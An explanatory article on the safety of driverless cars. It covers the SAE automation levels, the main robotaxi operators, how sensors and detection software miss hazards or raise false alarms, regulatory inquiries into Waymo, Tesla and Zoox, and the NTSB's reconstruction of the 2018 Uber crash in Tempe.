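# Driverless cars and human safety: what machines miss, what people miss, and which risk is smaller

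## What is handed over when a car drives itself?

In a driverless car, an automated driving system does all the driving, and no person in the car is responsible for it. Sensors on the body send data to a computer, whose software controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. Most driverless cars that the public can ride in are taxis, known in the industry as "robotaxis". A passenger orders one by phone and sits behind an empty driver's seat or in a cabin without one.

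Google began a self-driving car project in 2009 that became Waymo, now owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Chinese search company Baidu launched a service, Apollo Go, in 2021. Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, started theirs later.

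### One pedestrian, four jobs

Engineers commonly split driving into four jobs: perceiving, predicting, planning and acting. A human driver does all four, mostly without noticing. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour down a city street when a woman steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead.

The system first has to perceive her. Tesla uses only cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as Boshouwers explains in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*. Whatever the sensors, the software must turn their output into something like "a person, 25 metres ahead, half a metre into the lane, walking left".

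Then the car has to predict where the woman will be over the next few seconds, and her position is only a partial guide. In an essay written before any of these services opened to the public, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described how people cross the street near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They often step partly into the road expecting the second car, not the nearest one, to let them cross. So if the woman has a foot on the asphalt, she may be crossing now or waiting for this car to pass. Brooks also noticed that before people walk in front of a car, they look to the driver for a sign that he has seen them. With no driver to give that sign, the woman has less to go on than usual when she predicts what the car will do.

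Planning means choosing a path and a speed. The car can brake hard, slow gently, shift over within its lane, or carry on. Each option has drawbacks. If the car brakes hard for someone who only wanted to look down the road, for example, the vehicle behind may hit it.

Acting turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. The distance the car needs to stop limits the time available for the earlier steps. At 30 miles an hour the car covers 13.4 metres each second, and hard braking on a dry road slows it by roughly 7 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or about 13 metres. That leaves 12 of the 25 metres, which the car covers in nine-tenths of a second. It has to perceive, predict and plan within that time to stop short of her. A person glancing at a phone can lose all of that time before they start to perceive what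 is ahead.

This chain can produce two kinds of error. A miss, which engineers also call a false negative, is a failure to detect or correctly interpret something that matters for safety. For example, software can detect every cone on a road and still treat the lane behind them as open. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reaction to a hazard that is not there, such as braking for a shadow. With the same sensors and software, making the system brake on weaker evidence reduces misses but increases false alarms, and requiring stronger evidence does the reverse.

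### Who is responsible for watching

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into levels numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 the car may give warnings but controls nothing. Level 1 covers single aids, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. This is called driver assistance, and IIHS gives General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise as examples. Level 3 cars, which are very rare, let the person stop watching in specified conditions, but the person must stay in the driver's seat and take over when the system asks. A Level 4 car, such as Waymo's, does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so everywhere and in all conditions, but none exists yet.

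These numbers describe who is responsible for what, not how well the system drives. A very capable system is still Level 2 if its maker requires a person to watch it. Even a mediocre system would be Level 4 if its maker took that person away.

Tesla shows why this distinction matters, because it runs both kinds of system under similar names. The Full Self-Driving system it sells to car owners can handle much of the driving, but only under the driver's active supervision, as the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja points out in *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026). By February 2026, owners had covered more than eight billion miles with it. Those miles show how the software performed with a driver watching, but not how it would have performed alone, because nobody knows how many of the driver's interventions prevented a crash.

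With driver assistance, safety depends on both the system and the person, who has to notice when the system has missed the woman at the kerb and react within that fraction of a second. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising wears down attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Brooks worried that a person whose mind has wandered often needs more time to reorient than the road allows. A later section covers the evidence on this. In a driverless car, the software has to be good enough by itself and also has to recognise when it isn't. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a rider who spotted the danger would have no means of braking.

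### Limits, stops and repairs

The "certain conditions" of Level 4 are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the car's maker or a regulator has approved it. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". A newly licensed person, by contrast, may drive on the motorway in fog on her first day.

Operating limits change over time and can become stricter. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 to look into problems around construction sites, and began returning them at the end of July. Later that year, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred them from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard" there, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Three Waymo taxis had entered a closed, active construction zone on Route 101, and another had reportedly failed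 to comply with a police vehicle slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo suspended freeway service in other states as well, but its cars kept working on ordinary streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

When a driverless car cannot continue, it seeks a safe stop (a "minimal risk condition"), usually but not always at the roadside. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars halted where they were, which FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes as following their minimal-risk strategy. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan after what the police called a system failure. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that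 the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. A stationary car can't run anyone over, but the safety of the people inside and behind it depends on where it has stopped.

A driverless car in difficulty can also get help from people at a distance. In remote assistance, an employee gives advice that the car's software may accept or reject. In remote driving, the employee controls the car. Tesla's safety report includes collisions that happened during either kind of help, according to the French site Tesla Mag in *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Remote help is routine. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, according to the state regulator's figures in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about four times for every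 hundred rides, or roughly once every 200 miles. The count doesn't show how serious each case was.

Makers fix faults in the software itself through a software recall, a safety repair that they file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. They usually send the repair to every affected car as an update, so the cars seldom need to go to a garage. In 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because a software fault had led some of them to drive into standing water.

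### Who runs the services, and how large they are

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. It served 15 American cities at the end of October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), and gave 15 million rides in 2025, an average of 1.25 million a month. In September 2026 it gave 1,528,823 in California alone. Waymo says little about its fleet, but city estimates from Bloomberg, relayed in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars at the start of September, a third of them in San Francisco.

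Distance driven matters more than fleet size for judging safety. It is usually measured in rider-only miles, which are miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the car. Teslarati reported in *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) that Waymo had passed 200 million of them by September. The term is a little misleading, since many of these miles are driven without a rider either. In California, Hubbard reports, Waymo's cars were empty for 47.9% of the 33.3 million miles they drove from July to September. An empty car has no passenger who could be injured, though it can still hit a pedestrian.

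Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety staff on board and began removing them in January 2026. By Tesla's count, its cars had driven 3.1 million miles without safety staff by 18 October. Waymo covers that distance in California in about nine days. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety monitor still rides in Tesla's cars, so the service there counts as supervised driving. Tesla has expanded quickly elsewhere. By 12 November it offered rides around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), and a week later the Cybercab was carrying the public in Dallas as well as Austin.

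On 17 November, Texas's register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 for Tesla and 1,321 for Waymo. But a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders, as Teslarati warns in *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). The Bloomberg estimates from September put only around 500 Waymo cars at work in the Texan cities. Growth since then may explain some of the difference between the two Waymo figures, but probably not all of it.

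Zoox is much smaller. It builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, which ordinary US vehicle standards do not allow for. In July 2026 NHTSA granted it a two-year exemption to deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles a year. The exemption let Zoox plan its first paid rides, in Las Vegas from August, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026). Its earlier rides there and in San Francisco, Austin and Miami were free. The company counted more than 500,000 riders by the end of July.

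The major operator outside the United States is Baidu. Baidu (2026) reports that its Apollo Go service was in 30 cities as of October, including some, such as London and Hong Kong, where it was still testing. The fleet drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) between July and September, and more than 390 million kilometres in all. "Autonomous" here includes driving with someone at the wheel. According to FintecDaily's account of Baidu's results for the previous quarter, about two-thirds of the total was driven with nobody at the wheel. The July to September distance was probably reduced because Apollo Go's Wuhan operation, its largest in China, was idle for about four months after the outage and reopened only in part.

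### The trade-off

Human drivers are sometimes drunk, asleep or distracted. A machine is not, and it can keep all its sensors on a pedestrian at the kerb at three in the morning just as it does at noon. But it may also make different kinds of errors, in situations that human drivers handle without trouble.

As an invented example, suppose that human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes in a year on a certain set of streets, and that a driverless fleet covering the same distance has 30. The fleet has 70% fewer injury crashes. Twenty of its crashes are of the familiar kind, but any alert person would have avoided the other 10 without thinking.

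IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Yet three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101 that was closed to traffic. The crash figure compares the cars with human drivers as a whole, including those who are drunk or drowsy, while we judge the construction zone error against what one attentive person would do at the same scene. A car can be much safer than the average driver and still make mistakes that an attentive person would avoid.

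## What does the example of a car told to drive straight through a parking lot show?

In an informal example of that kind of mistake, someone programs a car to drive straight ahead through a parking lot, and a man loading his shopping steps backwards into its path. The car follows its instruction and hits him, where almost any human driver would have stopped. Nobody intended harm, and no part of the car broke.

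The parking lot example is deliberately ordinary. Debates about the ethics of driverless cars often start from a car that must either run over a group of schoolchildren or kill its own passengers. In The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research argued that ordinary crosswalks, turns and intersections raise much harder questions. The parking lot poses no dilemma, since everyone agrees that the car should stop, but the difficulty is how much a machine needs in order to do so.

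### Four versions of the car

The car in the example has no sensors, so it drives straight ahead and would hit anything in its path, whether a wall or a person.

A second car has the same instruction, plus a sensor that detects anything solid ahead and a rule to stop whenever something is in the way. This car avoids hitting the man if he is far enough away when the sensor detects him. But it also stops for a drifting plastic bag, and it might hardly move in a full parking lot on a Saturday. It doesn't react to a man walking briskly towards its path from the side until he is in front of it, by which time he may be too close. The sensor might also miss a chain across an entrance, which is only a few centimetres thick, or a pothole, which isn't a solid object. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software had led them to crash into chains, gates and other barriers, according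 to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

A third car recognises what things are and predicts how they will move, so it can drive past the plastic bag and brake for the man while he is still a step outside its path. It can still misjudge what it detects, and a good prediction doesn't stop other people from driving badly. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Tesla's account of a collision in an Austin parking lot in September 2025. Another car reversed out of an aisle, against the arrows on the ground. The Tesla taxi slowed and steered left, but the other driver kept reversing and hit its right side.

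The fourth car infers what it cannot see. Suppose a ball rolls out between two parked vans. The third car would track the ball and perhaps drive on once it had passed. The fourth slows down because a child may be running after the ball. But any parked van could hide a child, and a car that braked for every parked van would be very slow, so somebody has to decide how much delay to accept to reduce a given risk.

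A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how much can depend on that decision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Police reported no injuries, but NHTSA reported minor ones. Waymo said in a statement carried by Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026) that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

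That comparison is about reflexes, but BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* points out that a person who saw children, a school and a double-parked SUV might already have been driving more slowly. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so by a rough calculation from Waymo's figures, a car that braked just as hard over the same distance could have stopped completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 miles an hour. Waymo rounded its speeds, so the exact margin means little, but driving slightly more slowly might have prevented the contact. NHTSA opened an investigation that includes whether the car was cautious enough for a school area.

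### Stopping distances at 10 miles an hour

Suppose the car in the parking lot is travelling at 10 miles an hour, or 4.5 metres per second, and slows by 7 metres per second every second when braking. Suppose an attentive person takes 1.5 seconds to react and a machine takes 0.3. These figures are illustrative assumptions. Every car in the table stops about 1.4 metres after the brakes engage, and the rest of its stopping distance comes from the delay before braking.

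| Who is driving | Delay before braking | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | 1.5 s | 8.1 m |
| Machine that recognises the man at once | 0.3 s | 2.8 m |
| Machine that recognises the man 2 seconds late | 2.3 s | 11.7 m |

If the man steps out 9 metres ahead, the attentive person stops with almost a metre to spare. The machine that recognises him late hits him at the full 10 miles an hour, before it has begun to brake. Under these assumptions, the machine's fast reflexes save 1.2 seconds once it has recognised the man, so a recognition delay longer than that makes it slower than the person.

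Anticipation can make up for slow reflexes in the same way. If the person had already slowed to 5 miles an hour because the lot was busy, they would stop in 3.7 metres instead of 8.1.

### Where the example is right, and where it misleads

The example correctly shows that instructions leave a lot unsaid. If you tell a new driver to go straight through the lot to the exit, you don't need to add "unless somebody is in the way". She already knows to watch for people, as well as for a loose shopping trolley, a patch of ice or an attendant waving her back. A machine given only that instruction won't take account of people or these other exceptions unless engineers build that in, by writing rules or by training software on examples. It's hard to see where the list of exceptions would end.

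Sensors alone don't solve this, because a car can detect a hazard and drive on anyway, as a Waymo car did on a flooded road. Something similar may have happened outside a parking lot in Austin in August 2026, when a Tesla taxi reached a kerb extension marked with plastic posts. TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes a passenger's video in which the car creeps forward, backs up, creeps forward again and then drives through the posts. The back-and-forth movement suggests the software had detected something, though a video can't prove it.

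The example is misleading because no commercial driverless car is built to drive blind. It also compares a very bad machine with an attentive person. If that person spends 2 seconds looking at a phone before noticing the man, their stopping distance at 10 miles an hour rises to about 17 metres, longer than even the late machine's. The example can show that a certain kind of error is possible, but not how often real cars make it or whether real drivers do better.

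### Tesla's Summon

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature is probably the closest thing on sale to the car in the example. The owner stands in a parking lot and uses a phone to make the empty car drive over. Tesla classes the feature as a Level 2 system, so the owner has to supervise.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Actually Smart Summon in January 2025, covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars. *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) raised concern that users might not have time to react, because the car was too close to an obstacle or out of their line of sight. NHTSA closed the inquiry on 3 April 2026. Its *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents, of which 97 were crashes. None caused an injury or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically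 early in a session. The app didn't give these users a complete view around the car, so they couldn't always tell that it was about to hit something.

In two of the crashes, the cars were much like the car with no sensors, driving more or less blind for a few metres, although nobody designed them to. Snow had partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, Summon failed to detect the blockage, and the cars hit unoccupied parked vehicles. Both owners had the obstructed camera view on their phones but did not stop their cars.

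Tesla sent out six software updates in 2025. Four improved the detection of blocked cameras, and the other two improved the handling of gates and the detection of objects.

NHTSA closed the inquiry because incidents were rare and minor. It says they occurred in a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions. If "millions" means at least two million, fewer than one session in 12,000 had a known incident. The true rate is probably higher, since an owner who scrapes a bollard may not report it. The figure also doesn't show whether Summon does better or worse than its owners, because there is no matching count of how often people scrape bollards when they park themselves. NHTSA also states that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists.

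### Potholes, kerbs and chains

An owner using Summon is at least watching the car. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no brake pedal, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). By mid-November, NHTSA's database listed eight Cybercab crashes. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, citing the electric-car site Electrek, reports that four of them happened in driverless mode, all in Austin in August and September, and injured no one.

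In August a Cybercab drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a parking lot at up to 5 miles an hour. In September another drove over the raised concrete edge of a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a kerb, at up to 3 miles an hour. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* adds that the first car carried a safety monitor and the second carried a passenger. AutoGuide says AI wrote the article and its editors revised it, but its account of the two events matches the other reports.

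The pothole is easier to forgive, because water hides the depth of a hole and some human drivers would have gone in too. An attentive person would hardly have missed a raised edge, a sidewalk and a kerb one after another. The sidewalk incident is the closest of all these cases to the thought experiment, because the car kept going across ground where people walk. Still, failing to treat a strip of concrete as a barrier is a different error from failing to detect a person, and the filing doesn't show what the car would have done if someone had been standing there. At 3 miles an hour, and under the same assumptions as before, it could have stopped in about half a metre if it had recognised a person at once.

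In the other two driverless cases, people made the mistake. A vehicle backed into a Cybercab that had stopped at a parking lot exit, and a pickup truck rear-ended one in traffic. In June 2026, an SUV also reversed into a Tesla Model Y taxi that had stopped behind it in an Austin parking lot, according to a filing that Platform Aeronaut reproduces. Evidently, none of these drivers was as attentive as the human in the example.

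The remaining four Cybercab crashes happened with a test driver present and driver assistance switched on. They include a collision at 53 miles an hour on a Philadelphia highway and two that caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the descriptions as confidential, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault.

Driverless cars' crashes have been mild largely because the cars were moving slowly. Across 43 Tesla taxi crash reports, UA.News found a median speed before the crash of 1 mile an hour and a maximum of 29. The median is so low partly because some of the cars were standing still when another vehicle hit them. A car moving at walking pace will rarely hurt anyone, even when its software has misread the scene, so these reports are little help in judging how safe the same software would be at 50 miles an hour.

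Loynds (2026) notes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab has no lidar. That may contribute to some misses but can't fully explain them, because Waymo's cars have lidar and make similar mistakes. Waymo's filings, also reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, report that one of its cars struck a raised concrete kerb at 8 miles an hour in an Austin parking lot in November 2024, after encountering a car parked outside the marked spaces. In May 2026 another Waymo car scraped its underside on a pothole at a parking lot entrance in Dallas.

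Chains are a shared weakness too. Tesla taxis hit them at parking lot entrances in Austin in 2025 and Dallas in 2026, according to ArenaEV. NHTSA's *Crash scenarios involving supervised automation* (2026) quotes a report of a Level 4 car that ran into a chain hanging across part of a lot.

Another Waymo collision, in Austin in March 2026, shows why handling a single hazard correctly is not enough. Near a parking lot exit, the car correctly stopped for a traffic cone in its lane, but then moved left to get round it and hit the kerb.

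## How does a driverless car perceive and react, and how can it miss something?

The Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a traffic cone and then hit the kerb may not have detected the kerb, or may have detected it but steered too close. The damage would look the same either way, but the software fix would be different. Telling such cases apart requires knowing what the sensors measure and what the software does with the measurements.

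### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it from each direction. It is the only one of the three main sensors that can tell a red traffic light from a green one. The image doesn't contain distances, so the software has to estimate them, for example from the size of familiar objects or by comparing the views of two cameras. On an unlit road, a camera records little beyond the reach of the headlights, and low sun shining into the lens can wash out the objects ahead. Fog, airborne dust and a dirty lens also obscure its view.

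Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A reflection that returns after 200 billionths of a second came from something 30 metres away. Many thousands of pulses a second produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, and because lidar supplies its own light, it works by night as well as by day. The points spread out with distance, however. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they land 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, and a pedestrian there may return only a handful of points. Fog, smoke, heavy rain and the spray behind a lorry scatter the pulses, which can hide real objects or produce false ones.

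Radar times the echoes of radio waves to measure distance, and uses the shift in their frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Rain, fog and dust weaken radar much less than they weaken lidar, but radar is worse at determining direction. A beam 4 degrees wide spans 7 metres at 100 metres, about two traffic lanes, so a simple radar can't easily distinguish a car stopped in the lane from a sign beside it. The engineering site Hackaday pointed out in 2018 that a car that responded to every such echo would brake for billboards. It suggested that Tesla's software of the time gave more weight to the cameras for this reason, which might explain why a Tesla drove into a stopped fire engine at 65 miles an hour.

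None of these sensors can be relied on to detect a child behind a parked van.

Software combines the readings into one picture of the surroundings, a step called sensor fusion. The sensors can fill each other's gaps. For example, the camera identifies a shape as a person, the lidar measures her distance and the radar measures her speed. When the sensors disagree, a rule or a trained model determines which reading to use. In March 2023 a taxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, hit the back of an articulated bus that its lidar had located correctly. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the lidar data.

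### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has argued that extra kinds of sensor make a car less safe, because the software may rely on the wrong one when their readings conflict. Supporters of this approach add that people drive by sight, without lidar, and that cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car.

The bus crash supports Musk's point that disagreement between sensors is dangerous, but removing the lidar would not have helped, because the lidar detected the bus correctly. The main argument against relying on cameras alone is that a single condition, such as low sun or a cloud of dust, can degrade all the cameras facing the same way, so a second camera beside the first adds little. A radar would still return an echo from a car ahead in the dust, though the software would have to rely on it.

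NHTSA has been investigating this weakness in Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving system since October 2024. It opened the inquiry after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that this is often the last step before a recall.

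By then the count had reached nine crashes, and NHTSA was looking at six more that might be related, according to Just Auto. Tesla's software includes a system that should detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviews, the system either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's documents revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

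Tesla started work on an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare.

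On 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed. Tesla had until 12 August to reply, according to 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Electrek. When NHTSA sent the request, it had not closed the case or asked for a recall.

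The nine crashes show that Tesla's software sometimes failed to detect that its cameras were impaired. That failure would matter more in a taxi with no driver to warn. Nine crashes among millions of cars don't establish a crash rate, and nobody has shown how many of them radar would have prevented.

### From a reflection to the brakes

When the woman steps off the kerb ahead of the car, the sensors deliver unlabelled pixels, points and echoes. Detection software, usually a neural network trained on many labelled examples, picks out a cluster that seems to belong together, draws a box around it and gives it a score. A classifier then sorts the object into a category such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle.

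Next the software links the box to the boxes from earlier moments to form a track, which shows where she is heading and how fast. Suppose two readings a tenth of a second apart place her 50 and then 64 centimetres into the lane, which makes her speed 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace. If each reading can be wrong by 5 centimetres, that speed can be wrong by a metre per second, and she might hardly be moving. Over one second, the same errors leave the speed uncertain by only a tenth of a metre per second. A longer track therefore gives a much better idea of where she will be next.

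The software predicts her path from her track and from how things in her category usually move. Vehicles tend to follow their lane, while pedestrians at a crosswalk tend to cross. The planner compares her predicted path with the car's own and, if they meet, slows the car or steers it elsewhere. An error at one step affects the steps after it. If the classifier labels her as a vehicle, for example, the predictor may project that she will continue along the road.

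Some newer systems merge several of these steps into a single neural network, but they still have to use the same sensor signals to control the same brakes.

### Where to set the threshold

Detection scores are rarely 0 or 1, so engineers have to choose how high a score must be before the car brakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets 100 real hazards and a million harmless things such as shadows and plastic bags. With a high threshold, it misses 10 of the hazards and brakes needlessly 10 times. With a low threshold, it misses only 2 but brakes needlessly 1,000 times, so about 91% of its hard stops are unnecessary. Harmless objects are so common that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms.

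Switching to the low threshold avoids 8 misses but causes 990 extra needless stops, or about 124 for each miss avoided. That is worthwhile if hitting someone is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop. The same reasoning applies to a single object. Let *p* be the probability that it is a real hazard, *H* the harm of hitting it and *F* the average harm of braking for nothing. If braking would prevent the collision, the car should brake when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *H*). If *H* is a thousand times *F*, the car should brake hard when *p* is above about 0.1%.

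In practice the software's scores may be poor estimates of probability, and *F* changes from moment to moment, rising when a motorcyclist is close behind. In March 2025 Zoox filed a software recall for 258 vehicles that, according to NHTSA's recall notice, could brake hard unexpectedly when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist rapidly approached from behind. NHTSA attributed four collisions in part to the vehicles. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Claims Journal (2025) reported that two were rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists. Zoox had already updated the software by November 2024.

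It is less clear how often false alarms lead to crashes. The essay in IEEE Spectrum, by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, put the rate of rear-end collisions for self-driving cars at roughly twice that of human-driven cars, but gave no source. Not all rear-end collisions result from false alarms, since a driverless car can also be hit after braking sensibly for a red light.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into "phantom braking", or braking for no apparent reason, in 695,000 Teslas with driver assistance. Owners typically reported a sudden loss of 10 to 20 miles an hour at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. NHTSA identified no collisions among tens of thousands of reports. Most drivers had pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can't do. Some complaints came after Tesla switched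 from radar to cameras alone, so dropping the radar hadn't ended the false alarms. But reports to NHTSA fell from 45 in 2024 to 3 in the first half of 2026.

Better sensors and software can reduce both misses and false alarms. A car can also ease off the accelerator when evidence of a hazard is weak and brake hard only when it is strong. Both measures ease the trade-off between misses and false alarms but don't remove it.

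### Why ten misses in a row are not so unlikely

A detector gets many chances to find the same person. Suppose it processes ten images, or frames, a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of them. If each miss were independent of the others, like throws of a die, the chance of missing her for a full second, or ten frames in a row, would be 0.1 to the tenth power, which is one in ten billion.

Successive camera frames are not independent. If the software misses a woman in a dark coat against a dark hedge, it may miss her again a tenth of a second later, because the coat and hedge are the same and the light and angle have barely changed.

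In a slightly more realistic model, 19 out of 20 pedestrians are easier to detect, and the detector misses each of them in only about 6% of frames. The remaining one is hard to detect, and the detector misses that person in 90% of frames. The average miss rate is still about 10%, but almost all the risk of ten misses in a row now comes from the hard cases. That risk is about 1 in 20 times 0.9 to the tenth power, which is 1.7%, or about one pedestrian in 57. An estimate based only on the average would be too low by a factor of more than 100 million. These figures are invented, but any detector with a few persistently hard cases will behave this way.

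For the car approaching the woman at the kerb, those ten frames last one second. It had nine-tenths of a second to spare.

Several sensors can all miss the same object. If a camera and a lidar each miss an object 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, both would miss it 1% of the time. The true figure is higher when the misses share a cause, such as smoke that blocks both sensors or a single classifier that misclassifies the data from both.

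### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed, but the road was dry and had street lighting. A Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving software approached at about 45 miles an hour, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. It hit Herzberg and killed her.

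The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had a roof-mounted lidar with a range of more than 100 metres, eight radars with a range of up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras. None of these sensors reported a fault.

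| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
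| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away, nearly four times the distance the car needed to stop. The hardest braking that Uber's software allowed, which slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, would have stopped it in about 28 metres.

The software wasted the distance because each time it reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without them it could not detect that she was moving sideways, so it treated her as stationary. When it kept one classification long enough to build a new track, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Then the classification changed and it started again. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test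 drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around what it now classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, the pedestrian had moved too far into the lane for that to work, and the software registered an emergency. The car still didn't brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, to give the software time to check the hazard and the supervisor time to take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Nothing alerted the supervisor when the pause began.

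When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limit. In that situation the software was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually. It wasn't allowed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

The car was doing 43 miles an hour 1.2 seconds before impact and had some 22 metres left. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, if it had braked at Uber's limit at once instead of pausing, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 miles an hour rather than 39. Police estimated that on this road the car could brake harder than that, at about 9 metres per second every second, which would have stopped it in 21 metres, just short of her. The calculation ignores the time brakes take to build up pressure and Herzberg's own movement. A slower car would have given her more time to get clear.

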